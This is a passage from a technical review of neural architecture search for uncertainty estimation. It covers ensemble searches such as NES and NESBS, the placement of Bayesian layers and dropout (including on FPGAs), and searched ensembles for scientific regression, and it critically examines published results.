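Zaidi and colleagues added a reward for disagreement to ForwardSelect to make the ensembles more diverse. With careful tuning, this slightly improved the NES-RS ensembles, but it made the NES-RE ensembles worse. They also tried choosing the networks with the lowest validation loss, learning a separate weight for each member, and weighting members by their likelihood. None of these did better than plain ForwardSelect with equal weights. The likelihood weights changed the NLL only in the fourth or fifth decimal place, because all the networks were about equally good.

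### Giving deep ensembles the same choice

NES also picks its ten networks from hundreds, while an ordinary deep ensemble uses whatever ten training runs produce. Part of NES's gain could therefore come from picking lucky runs rather than from the choice of architectures.

Zaidi and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, using the DARTS search space. They trained one optimised architecture from 200 random starts and used ForwardSelect to choose the ensemble from the resulting networks. This improved the deep ensembles, but they were still worse than NES. The strongest of these ensembles used 200 networks to find an architecture by random search and another 200 to build the pool. With the same total of 400 networks, both versions of NES had a lower NLL. With only 200, NES-RE still had a lower NLL and NES-RS was about level. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

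This is good evidence that varying the architecture contributes something, since the training routine and the selection step are the same on both sides. The experiment isn't possible in NAS-Bench-201, which has only three trained copies of each architecture, so nobody knows how much of the 3.1-point gain on clean CIFAR-100 comes from selection.

On Fashion-MNIST, the members of the random-search deep ensemble had a higher average loss than those of most NES ensembles, although the search had picked their architecture for its low loss. The original network had scored well partly because of its random initialization, and the retrained copies lost that advantage. NES retains it by keeping the trained networks themselves. Initialization mattered much less on CIFAR-10.

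In the DARTS space, the evidence for NES-RE under corruption is stronger on some datasets than on others. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10, NES-RE has an error of 37.4%, compared with 41.1% for the deep ensemble chosen on corrupted images, and the confidence intervals are far apart. On CIFAR-100, the errors are 61.4% and 64.3%, but the intervals (±1.4 and ±3.2) overlap. On Tiny ImageNet, the errors are almost equal, at 70.2% and 70.5%.

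Neural Ensemble Search takes a lot of computation. Training 400 networks took 267 GPU-hours on CIFAR, and training 200 took 600 GPU-hours on Tiny ImageNet. A deep ensemble of ten DARTS networks, including the architecture search, takes about as much computation as training 42 networks. NES-RS can train its whole pool in parallel. It also needs little validation data, and cutting the validation set to a tenth hardly changed the loss of the chosen ensemble.

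### Cheaper ensemble searches

To reduce computation, Zaidi and colleagues also tried filling the pool from a supernet. They tested two kinds of weight sharing, choosing an ensemble using the shared weights and then training its members properly. This took much less computation than NES-RS and NES-RE but produced worse ensembles, which they attribute to the unreliable rankings that shared weights give.

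*Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling* extends the same shortcut with a method called NESBS. NESBS can draw the ensemble members independently from its distribution over architectures, or it can update them all together, moving each candidate towards architectures with a low validation loss while pushing the candidates apart. A coefficient $\delta$ controls how strongly they are pushed apart. *SQUAD* (2026), which presents a method for ensembles of networks that can stop computing early on easy inputs, discusses NESBS as a way of finding members that are accurate and different from one another.

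The theory behind the second influence is weak. It relies on the fact that if two networks have different losses, their predictions must differ by at least a certain amount. But two networks with equal losses can also make completely different predictions. The two specialists in the earlier example both have an NLL of 1.20, so by this argument they have no diversity, although they complement each other perfectly.

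In practice NESBS is cheap and works fairly well. In NAS-Bench-201 it took 1.1 to 1.2 GPU-hours, against 5.1 for NES-RS. The same tests are also a useful outside check on NES-RS, and the results are much less flattering than the original ones. The errors below are for ensembles of three, in per cent:

| Ensemble | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | DARTS space, CIFAR-10 | DARTS space, CIFAR-100 |
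|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.75 | 25.27 | 2.42 | 14.56 |
| NES-RS | 5.83 | 25.58 | 2.50 | 15.24 |
| NESBS, independent draws | 5.76 | 25.39 | 2.41 | 14.70 |
| NESBS, candidates pushed apart | 5.92 | 25.00 | 2.36 | 14.55 |

NES-RS does worse than the deep ensemble in all four columns. The differences in NAS-Bench-201 are within the noise, but the three-point gain on CIFAR-100 that Zaidi and colleagues found does not appear. A smaller pool may be the reason. In the DARTS space, NES-RS chose from only 50 networks instead of 400, and it was compared with an ensemble of a well-optimised architecture.

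More diversity also didn't produce a better ensemble in the DARTS space on CIFAR-100. Members of the NES-RS ensemble disagreed on 14.1% of images, compared with 12.5% for the deep ensemble, but their average error was 17.2% instead of 16.2%, and the ensemble as a whole performed worse. NESBS with candidates pushed apart fell between the two on both disagreement and average error, and its ensemble performed about as well as the deep ensemble. These comparisons use error and resistance to adversarial attack, so they don't show whether NESBS improves calibration.

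Other methods save computation in different ways. *One-Shot Neural Ensemble Architecture Search by Diversity-Guided Search Space Shrinking* (2021) trains a supernet on several paths at once, averages their predictions, and uses a measure of diversity to discard operations before an evolutionary search begins. *Augmenting Novelty Search with a Surrogate Model to Engineer Meta-Diversity in Ensembles* (2022) avoids most of the training required by an earlier version of its method, which trained every network in the population at every step to measure how much their errors differed. The newer version trains a model on a sample of architectures to predict that difference from descriptions of two networks alone. This allowed a longer search over a wider space, and accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN improved considerably. However, the model only predicts differences between pairs, and an ensemble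 of ten can contain many pairs that differ without being a good set.

*Co-Evolved Spiking Neural Network Ensembles via Marginal Contribution Fitness* (2026) evolves each ensemble member in a separate population and links the populations through a shared fitness signal. The members are spiking networks, which communicate in pulses and suit special low-power chips. One reason for using several small networks is to reduce the search space. A network of 100 neurons has 10,000 possible directed connections, while four networks of 25 neurons have only 2,500 in total. However, the members can't exchange information until the final step combines their outputs, so the method suits only problems that can be split among networks working separately.

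*AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) goes back to copies of a single architecture, for predicting whether people will click on a link. It tries to judge whether an ensemble of a new architecture would beat the current one without training the whole ensemble. Assuming that all copies have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors, a standard formula gives the variance of the averaged error:

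$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

An ensemble of ten copies of an architecture with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.8$ has a variance of 0.82. An architecture with $\sigma^2=1.1$ and $\rho=0.6$ is worse alone, but an ensemble of ten copies has a variance of 0.70. A search can therefore select for how well networks combine even if every member has the same architecture.

### Varying the training settings instead

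Ensemble members can differ in more than architecture. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture fixed and varied hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the strength of regularization. They built hyper-deep ensembles by searching randomly over these settings and combining them with several random starts, so members can differ in either. They report improvements over deep ensembles on image classification with four architectures, from a small fully connected network to a Wide ResNet. A second version shares most of the weights between members to save memory and computation.

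Zaidi and colleagues compared NES with a method of this kind. They trained the DARTS architecture with random learning rates and weight decay, and used ForwardSelect on the resulting pool. Another pool kept the DARTS cell and varied only the network's depth and width. Both methods had the same corrupted validation images as NES. The figures are errors in per cent for ensembles of ten:

| What varies between members | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, severity 5 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, severity 5 |
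|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 8.2 | 43.3 | 28.8 | 68.4 |
| Learning rate and weight decay | 8.1 | 40.8 | 28.1 | 67.2 |
| Depth and width | 8.0 | 42.1 | 28.8 | 67.9 |
| Cell (NES-RS) | 8.0 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 61.3 |
| Cell (NES-RE) | 7.7 | 34.9 | 28.4 | 60.7 |

On clean images, it makes little difference what varies between the ensemble members, and on CIFAR-100 the hyperparameter ensemble has the lowest error. Varying two training settings is also much simpler than searching for cells, so it is a strong alternative when the test data will resemble the training data.

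On corrupted images, NES is ahead by six or seven points. The pools share the same selection step and validation images, so those can't explain the difference. But the fixed cell came from a search on clean images, while the NES pools contain hundreds of cells, some of which are probably inherently robust. Jung and colleagues' results in NAS-Bench-201 show how much wiring alone can change robustness to attack. NES may therefore be ahead because it can pick robust cells, not because the cells differ from one another. Training ten copies of the most robust cell in the NES ensemble would help distinguish these explanations. AutoDEUQ, a method for scientific regression, varies architecture and training settings together.

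### One larger network instead of an ensemble

NES assumes that an ensemble is worth having. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single larger network can provide the same benefits, including better uncertainty estimates, and that diversity is not what makes ensembles good at estimating uncertainty.

Their argument starts by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by $U=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0 when one class gets all the probability. For an ensemble,

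$$U(\text{ensemble})=\text{variance between members}+\text{average }U\text{ of the members}.$$

Suppose two members of an ensemble give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in a two-class problem. Each member has an uncertainty of 0.18, and the variance between their predictions, summed over both classes, is 0.32. The averaged prediction of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.50, which is the sum of 0.18 and 0.32. The variance is usually expected to grow on unfamiliar data.

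The variance between members' predictions grows on shifted images. Abe and colleagues measured it for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. They used ordinary test images and shifted ones, which included corrupted versions of the originals and new photographs of the same classes. But individual members are also less certain about shifted images. When the researchers compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance differed by only a few per cent. Disagreement between members therefore gave no warning of the shift beyond that given by the members' own uncertainty.

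For the Brier score, the variance equals the improvement from averaging. In the same example, the members have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, with an average of 0.82, and the ensemble has 0.50, which is lower by the variance of 0.32. So diversity improves predictions on individual images. To test whether a bigger network would improve predictions on the same images, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of similar overall performance. The gains were strongly correlated, and the images that benefited from ensembling were mostly the ones that benefited from extra width.

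Finally, they tested robustness. Across many single networks, performance on ordinary images closely predicts performance on shifted images. Ensembles followed the same relationship for accuracy, NLL, Brier score and calibration error, so they improved on shifted images about as much as their improvement on ordinary images would predict. Abe and colleagues report that these conclusions also hold for ensembles of different architectures, the kind NES builds.

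This undercuts the explanation for why NES can beat a deep ensemble of the same size, but not the finding itself, because Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles outperform their members and ask what else could. The ECE figures on corrupted CIFAR-10 fit their account well, since NES-RE gained accuracy there without making less confident predictions. Their account fits less well with the errors of NES-RE and the AmoebaNet deep ensemble, which are nearly the same on clean CIFAR-10 (9.4% and 9.7%) but 37.4% and 42.7% at severity 5. Selection on corrupted images may explain this gap, since the ensembles in Abe and colleagues' experiments had no comparable advantage.

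Neither paper compares NES with a single larger network that needs as much computation per prediction, which is the comparison that would matter most to a user. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the computation of one member for every prediction, so the single network should be about ten times the size of a member, with its architecture chosen on the same validation images. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in deeper and wider ResNets, so the larger network may be poorly calibrated and should also have a fitted temperature. The shifted images in these experiments all belong to classes the networks know, so the results don't show whether disagreement between different architectures helps to flag classes they have never seen.

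## Searching for the placement of Bayesian layers and dropout

Making part of a single network random is a way to estimate uncertainty with less compute than an ensemble. Repeated runs on the same input then give different outputs, and how much they vary indicates how uncertain the network is. Since 2021, a few research groups have used search to choose which part to make random.

### Bayesian layers and the cost of repeated runs

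In an ordinary layer, each weight is a single number. In a Bayesian layer, each weight is a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, and the layer draws new weights every time it runs. The prediction is the average over $T$ runs with different draws $w_t$:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,w_t)$$

Suppose a network with a random last layer uses one logit to choose between two classes, and three runs give logits of −1, 3 and 7. The corresponding probabilities are 0.27, 0.95 and 1.00, which average 0.74. With every weight fixed at its mean, the same network would output a logit of 3, which gives a probability of 0.95.

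Zeng, Lesnikowski and Alvarez (2018), in *The Relevance of Bayesian Layer Positioning to Model Uncertainty*, describe the usual way to train such layers. The exact distribution of the weights given the data is too hard to compute, so training fits a simpler one, $q$, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term is the NLL on the training data $\mathcal{D}$, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The second measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$, a distribution fixed before training, and keeps the spread of the weights from shrinking to zero. A weight that the training data hardly constrain therefore keeps a wide distribution. Monte Carlo dropout is a cruder version of the same idea that only randomizes which units are switched off.

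With $N$ random layers, $S$ runs take $NS$ layer computations. If only the last $L$ layers are random, the network can compute the first $N-L$ once, store the result and repeat only the rest, which takes $(N-L)+LS$ layer computations. For 100 runs of 18 layers that each take the same amount of computation, the total is 1,800 when every layer is random and 117 when only the last one is. Making only the first layer random saves no computation, because every later layer then gets a different input in each run.

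In *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Fan, Ferianc and colleagues (2021) measured the time saved by storing the intermediate result on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. With dropout in only the last layer of a ResNet-18, storing the result cut the time for 100 runs from 44.97 to 1.22 milliseconds. With dropout in the last two thirds of the layers, it cut the time for 50 runs only from 22.48 to 18.90 milliseconds.

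### Which layers to make random

The rule that a few random layers near the output are enough comes partly from Zeng and colleagues. They tested it with active learning, where a network starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly receives labels for those with the most uncertain predictions. Better uncertainty estimates should select more useful images and so reduce errors. Their four-layer network started with 20 labelled handwritten digits from MNIST and ended with 1,000. When it selected images by entropy, its final test error was 2.63% with only the last layer random, 3.67% with all four random and 7.50% with only the first random.

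Two other results weaken this evidence. Zeng and colleagues also ran the experiment with images picked at random, without using uncertainty. The network with a random last layer still had the lower error, 5.58% against 6.62%, the same difference of 1.04 points, so it may simply have been the better classifier. The ranking of the layers also changed with the measure of uncertainty. When images were picked by one minus the network's largest probability, a random first layer gave an error of 2.70%, compared with 3.56% for the fully random network.

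Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, made the comparison on a much larger network, a Wide ResNet, averaging over three training runs:

| Random part | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61 | 0.187 | 79.33 | 0.862 |
| All layers | 94.69 | 0.214 | 77.68 | 0.944 |
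| First layer | 95.70 | 0.187 | 79.49 | 0.861 |
| Last layer | 95.60 | 0.189 | 78.92 | 0.933 |
| Last block and last layer | 95.59 | 0.168 | 79.00 | 0.834 |

Making every layer random gave the worst results on both datasets. Making only the last layer random, the most common shortcut, was no better than an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-100 it was worse. Making the last block random too lowered the NLL at almost the same accuracy. With a different method of fitting the random weights, the best placement Sharma and colleagues found was in the first layer and first block. They also prove that a wide enough network needs only $n$ random biases, somewhere before its last layer, to approximate any continuous distribution over $n$ outputs.

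The position of dropout alone can make a large difference. In *Optimizing Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks on an FPGA-based Accelerator*, Ferianc, Que and colleagues (2021) classified heartbeats with small LSTMs, networks that process a signal step by step, and tried dropout in every combination of layers. Two of their networks had three layers of eight units and dropout in only one layer. With dropout in the middle layer, accuracy was 93% and average entropy on random noise was 0.14. With dropout in the first layer, accuracy was 89% and entropy was 0.60. This difference in entropy is about three times the standard deviation between training runs in another of their three-layer networks (0.14). The most uncertain network had its dropout as far from the output as possible, contrary to the usual rule.

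The best placement therefore seems to depend on the network, the training method and the score, which is a reasonable argument for searching. Placement can also be chosen by unit instead of by layer. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) selects units by their importance in a trained network and makes only their weights random.

### Searching with generated outliers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Model Architecture Adaption for Bayesian Neural Networks*, combined the choice of which layers are Bayesian with an ordinary architecture search. For every layer, their search chooses a width (seven options for MNIST), an activation function (six), the kernel size if the layer is a convolution (three), and whether the layer is Bayesian. To save time, it places Bayesian layers only from the last layer backwards, so a five-layer network has six possible placements. With the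 other choices, the search space for their MNIST network, which has two convolutions and three fully connected layers, contains about seven billion architectures. For CIFAR-10 they used a larger template based on ResNet-18.

A small network called the controller turns a list of 256 trainable numbers into a probability for every option in every layer. At each step the search runs only the most probable options, which saves memory. Early versions sometimes settled on poor designs, so Wang and colleagues added noise. For the first 20 epochs the search picks options using the noise alone, and after that it adds shrinking amounts of noise to the controller's probabilities. As in DARTS, training alternates between fitting the weights to training data and fitting the controller to validation data.

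Wang and colleagues generate the outliers with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder maps an image to a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in a latent space, which has far fewer dimensions than the image. Its decoder turns a point drawn from that Gaussian back into an image. To produce outliers, they draw the point from a wider Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma+\beta$. For example, if one coordinate has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all ordinary draws fall between 0.3 and 0.7. With $\beta=1$, they fall between −1.7 and 2.7. The resulting images keep some features of the training data but may not resemble any training image, which makes them a harder test than pixel noise.

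Some of these images may not be outliers. Variational autoencoders usually pack the training images into a region of latent space only a few units wide, so moving one unit from a 3 could produce a well-formed 5. The search would then reward uncertainty about an ordinary digit.

The controller minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{val}=\mathrm{NLL}+\alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{in}-\gamma\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{out}$$

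The two variances measure how much the outputs change between runs, one on normal validation images and the other on generated outliers. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.01, which made the three terms similar in size after one epoch. A network without random layers has no variance on either kind of image, so the last two terms are zero. Random layers lower the loss only if the outputs vary more on outliers than on normal images, by enough to offset any increase in NLL.

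The training loss for the weights is computed without outliers. Wang and colleagues retrain the chosen network after the search, so the outliers can affect it only through its architecture. Their ablation is therefore an unusually direct test of whether the search objective matters.

### The effect of the outliers

The ablation compares three searches on MNIST. The certainty gap is the network's average confidence on MNIST minus its average confidence on Fashion-MNIST:

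| Search | Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Certainty gap |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 99.23 | 0.042 |
| Generated images without extra noise ($\beta=0$) | 99.08 | 0.004 |
| Generated outliers ($\beta=1$) | 99.10 | 0.203 |

Adding outliers to the objective made the gap almost five times as large and lowered accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. So networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how they respond to unfamiliar images, and a search can find the ones that respond better.

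The middle row gives a rough idea of the noise. With $\beta=0$ the generated images resemble the training data, so the two variance terms should nearly cancel and leave a search for likelihood alone. If the first search also used only likelihood, the first two rows are repeats of the same search, and they differ by 0.038. Across the three full runs, the average confidence on Fashion-MNIST had a standard deviation of 0.050. The gain of 0.16 is larger than either figure, though three runs are a small sample.

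A more serious concern is that Wang and colleagues chose $\beta=1$ after comparing certainty gaps on Fashion-MNIST itself. They also tuned the controller's noise on MNIST for the best balance of accuracy and certainty gap. The search never used Fashion-MNIST images, but its settings were partly fitted to the outliers in the final test. They kept the same settings for CIFAR-10, so the results there are better evidence. The outliers are the house numbers in SVHN, and every random method uses ten runs or ten members:

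| Method | Accuracy (%) | Certainty, CIFAR-10 (%) | Certainty, SVHN (%) | Gap | NLL, CIFAR-10 | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.8 | 99.2 | 94.7 | 0.045 | 0.754 | 11 |
| All layers Bayesian | 91.9 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 0.048 | 0.654 | 188 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.1 | 96.7 | 93.8 | 0.030 | 1.221 | 102 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.8 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 0.044 | 0.730 | 104 |
| Searched network | 91.4 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 0.188 | 0.742 | 35 |

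The searched network had by far the largest gap and took a third of the ensemble's time. On MNIST, the ensemble had the largest gap to Fashion-MNIST, 0.279, while the searched network had the second largest and took half as long.

### Problems with the comparison

A gap in average certainty does not show how well a network detects outliers. If the searched network had a certainty of 0.5 on 39% of the SVHN images and the same distribution of certainties on the rest as on CIFAR-10, the average would match the measured 0.796, but the AUROC would be only about 69%. If it had a certainty of 0.796 on every SVHN image, the AUROC would be at least 92%. The ensemble could also detect outliers well despite its small gap, if its certainties were slightly but reliably lower on SVHN.

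Lowering confidence on every image can also widen a gap without changing the order of any two images, but this probably explains only a small part of the result. In a simplified two-class calculation, a temperature of about 1.17 would lower the ensemble's certainty on CIFAR-10 to the searched network's 98.4% and raise its gap to 0.06, still far below 0.188.

The baselines are suspiciously weak, so beating them is less impressive than beating well-trained ones. Averaging ten networks normally makes predictions less certain. On MNIST it lowered certainty from 99.8% to 98.0%, but on CIFAR-10 the ensemble has the same accuracy and certainty as a single network, which suggests that its members made nearly identical predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harder task may need more than ten members, but that would not explain why ten did no better than one. Their Monte Carlo dropout network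 was only 93.4% accurate on MNIST, while Fan and colleagues reached 99.3% with dropout in every layer of a similar network.

Something also went wrong in the tests on corrupted images. At the mildest level of corruption, all five methods were between 9.8% and 11.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. The ensembles that Zaidi and colleagues tested still classified more than 80% of mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. Perhaps the images were in the wrong format for the networks or no longer matched their labels. The certainty gaps on those images are best ignored.

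On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the search did not improve the probabilities. The searched network's NLL is about the same as the ensemble's and worse than the fully Bayesian network's. Its average confidence is seven percentage points above its accuracy, so its ECE must be at least 7%. The outliers made the network less confident about images of house numbers, but it remained overconfident about CIFAR-10 images.

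Wang and colleagues also tried the method on heart disease and loan records, using random numbers as outliers, and report that the searched network had the largest certainty gap on both. Their own figures contradict this for heart disease. The fully Bayesian network's certainty is 0.951 on real patients and 0.698 on random ones, so its gap is 0.253 (the published table gives 0.153), compared with 0.175 for the searched network. On the loan data, the searched network does have the largest gap after similar corrections.

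Wang and colleagues compared the searched MNIST network with a hand-designed network whose last one, two or more layers were random. The searched network was more accurate and had a better certainty gap, but it could also differ in widths, kernels and activation functions, so it is unclear how much the placement of the Bayesian layers contributed. Testing this by keeping the searched architecture and changing only the number of random layers would take at most six training runs on MNIST.

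### Choosing dropout for a chip

Researchers at Imperial College London and several collaborators approached the same question through hardware design. They use Monte Carlo dropout because it needs little more than a source of random zeros and ones on the chip. In 2021, Fan and colleagues presented an accelerator with a simple search that chose how many of the last layers should have dropout and how many times, from 3 to 100, to run those layers.

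They measured calibration by ECE on ordinary test images and uncertainty by average predictive entropy (aPE) on random noise. Higher aPE is better, and the maximum for ten classes is 2.30. Later papers from the group kept both scores. Unlike Wang and colleagues' gap, aPE involves no comparison with ordinary images, so a network that is unsure about everything gets a high score. Noise is also easy to recognize as an outlier, and the advantage that Zaidi and colleagues found on it did not extend to images of house numbers.

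*When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit* (2023) combined dropout with networks that have several outputs at different depths. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA*, a later paper from the same group, searches over the kind of dropout. The user fixes the positions, and the search picks one of four kinds for each. Random dropout switches off single points in a layer's output, block dropout switches off whole patches, and Bernoulli dropout switches off points or whole channels. These three make a new random choice in every run, whereas the fourth, Masksembles, cycles through a few masks fixed in advance. With four positions, a ResNet-18 has $4^4=256$ configurations.

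The search has two stages:

1. Train one supernet, picking a kind of dropout at random for each position at every training step. Dropout has no weights of its own, so all 256 configurations use exactly the same ones.
2. Run an evolutionary algorithm on the finished supernet. It scores a group of configurations on validation images, keeps the best, and makes new ones by changing a position at random or by mixing two parents position by position.

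A Gaussian process predicts how long each configuration would take on the chip, because compiling every candidate would be too slow. The search took about ten hours on one GPU for ResNet-18 and two hours for the smaller LeNet. The ResNet's running time varied only from 15.4 to 18.7 milliseconds with the kind of dropout chosen. The paper's headline figure of 33 times better energy efficiency than a GPU, which is for LeNet, is therefore mostly due to the chip.

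Que, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Deep Learning Acceleration with Customizable Design Flow Automation*, widened the search to include network size. Their program chooses how many weights to remove, how far to shrink the layers, the dropout rate and the number of layers with dropout. Since each candidate must be trained separately, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and next tries the settings with the largest expected improvement. The score is a weighted sum of accuracy, ECE, aPE and the number of arithmetic operations, with equal weights in their experiments. A candidate that breaks one of the user's limits gets a very large penalty.

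### Different scores, different winners

All three searches included a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and in each one the winner depended on the score. The last column is again a rough estimate of average confidence:

| What the search varied | Chosen for | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | aPE | Accuracy + ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dropout layers and runs (2021) | Accuracy | 92.9 | 4.7 | 0.38 | 97.7 |
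| Number of dropout layers and runs (2021) | ECE | 90.0 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 91.1 |
| Number of dropout layers and runs (2021) | aPE | 91.1 | 2.7 | 1.27 | 93.9 |
| Kind of dropout (2024) | Accuracy | 91.5 | 5.5 | 0.78 | 97.0 |
| Kind of dropout (2024) | ECE | 91.3 | 3.6 | 0.63 | 94.9 |
| Kind of dropout (2024) | aPE | 91.2 | 7.4 | 0.99 | 98.6 |
| Network size and dropout (2025) | Accuracy | 88.7 | 8.8 | 0.47 | 97.5 |
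| Network size and dropout (2025) | ECE | 87.6 | 7.5 | 0.26 | 95.1 |
| Network size and dropout (2025) | aPE | 88.1 | 7.6 | 1.65 | 95.7 |

In every study, the design with the lowest ECE is less accurate than the one chosen for accuracy and has the lowest average confidence of the three. The calibration searches in NATS-Bench showed the same pattern, and the same objection applies, because none of the three studies compares its winners with a temperature-scaled network. In the 2021 study, the accuracy gap is 2.9 points, and temperature scaling the more accurate design might have improved its calibration without that loss.

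Differences in entropy on noise are harder to attribute to accuracy or confidence. In the 2025 study, the architectures with the best ECE and the best aPE have almost the same accuracy and average confidence on ordinary images, but their entropies on noise are 0.26 and 1.65. The best-ECE architecture has dropout in one layer, and the best-aPE architecture has it in three. Across the candidates, the number of dropout layers had a correlation of 0.46 with aPE, while a higher dropout rate was associated with slightly lower aPE.

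Smaller differences in entropy may be due to chance. Fan and colleagues trained every network five times, and the aPE of a ResNet-18 had a standard deviation of about 0.27. The whole range of aPE in the 2024 study is 0.36, from a single supernet. Of the three networks that won on accuracy, ECE and aPE in that study, only the accuracy winner mixes kinds of dropout, and it leads by 14 test images in 10,000. The other two use the same kind in all four positions, which an engineer might have chosen without a search. The published results also list the all-Masksembles network twice, with an ECE of 3.6% in one place and 7.4% in another, so at least one figure is wrong. In the same study's VGG network, however, mixed designs won on both accuracy and ECE.

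Que and colleagues conclude that no single configuration is best on every measure, but one of their balanced designs is close to the best on all three, with an accuracy of 88.2%, an ECE of 7.5% and an aPE of 1.59. For their LeNet, the most accurate design and the one with the lowest ECE are nearly tied, with accuracies of 99.10% and 99.07% and ECEs of 0.56% and 0.55%. They also report a correlation of −0.93 between accuracy and ECE, so the more accurate candidates were usually better calibrated. Some of that correlation may come from candidates that pruning had damaged, because the search allowed networks with up to 95% of their weights removed.

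### Complex-valued networks

The latest paper in this line, *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), searches for where to place dropout in complex-valued networks. These networks directly process the real and imaginary parts of complex numbers, such as those that radar and magnetic resonance scanners record. Each random layer can have dropout on the real part, the imaginary part or both, which gives $3^N$ configurations for $N$ layers. An evolutionary search chooses among them and can limit the number of dropout units to save space on the chip.

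On a radar dataset of human activities, searching for accuracy produced a network with 89.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.65%, while searching for calibration produced one with 77.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.53%. The second network is more than twelve points less accurate, and its improvement in ECE could easily be measurement noise. A minimum accuracy requirement would have excluded it.

The results on satellite radar images of Houston are much more favourable. The network chosen for accuracy was 87.1% accurate with an ECE of 7.4%, and the one chosen for ECE was 86.5% accurate with an ECE of 1.3%. The change in placement therefore lowered calibration error by six points and accuracy by about half a point. The design that Zhang and colleagues treat as the manual default, with dropout on both parts of all six random layers, was 85.3% accurate with an ECE of 6.2%. It used twelve dropout units,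 against seven and eight for the searched networks, so adding more dropout did not improve the results. Fitting a temperature to the more accurate network would show how much of the improvement in calibration needed a search.

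## Searched ensembles for regression in the sciences

Scientists often need a network to predict a quantity, such as sea temperature or how well a molecule dissolves in water, with an error bar. Regression, as this task is called, has no classes and no softmax, so researchers have to estimate the uncertainty in another way. A small group, mostly connected with Argonne National Laboratory in the US, has used architecture search to build ensembles for regression.

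### Predicting a mean and a variance

The network has two outputs for each input $x$. The mean $\mu(x)$ is its prediction, and the variance $\sigma^2(x)$ is its estimate of the squared error to expect. Training minimises the NLL of a Gaussian with that mean and variance:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}$$

The first term penalises wide error bars, and the second penalises errors that are large for the predicted variance. If the prediction is off by 2, the loss without the constant is 2.00 at a variance of 1, 1.19 at a variance of 4 and 1.51 at a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here.

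One such network can still be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training data. An ensemble of $K$ networks adds a second source of uncertainty, their disagreement. By the law of total variance,

$$\sigma^2(x)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2(x)}_{\text{noise in the data}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(\mu_k(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{ignorance of the model}}$$

Suppose three networks predict sea temperatures of 14, 15 and 19 degrees, with variances of 1, 2 and 3. The variances average 2. The predictions average 16, and their squared distances from 16 are 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.67. Adding the two averages gives a total variance of 6.67, or a standard deviation of 2.6 degrees. The searched ensembles described below divide the sum of squared distances by $K-1$ instead of $K$, where $K$ is the number of networks. This gives a total variance of 9 and a standard deviation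 of 3 degrees.

Researchers call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More training data should shrink only the second. In practice the estimates mix the two, because a network learns its variance from its own errors, whatever their cause. QM9, a standard collection of small molecules, contains values computed without random noise. Yet in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, most of the uncertainty estimated by a network trained on QM9 was aleatoric. The opposite happened in *Bayesian optimized deep ensemble for uncertainty quantification of deep neural networks* (2024), a study of nuclear reactor temperatures, where some of the noise appeared as disagreement between ensemble members.

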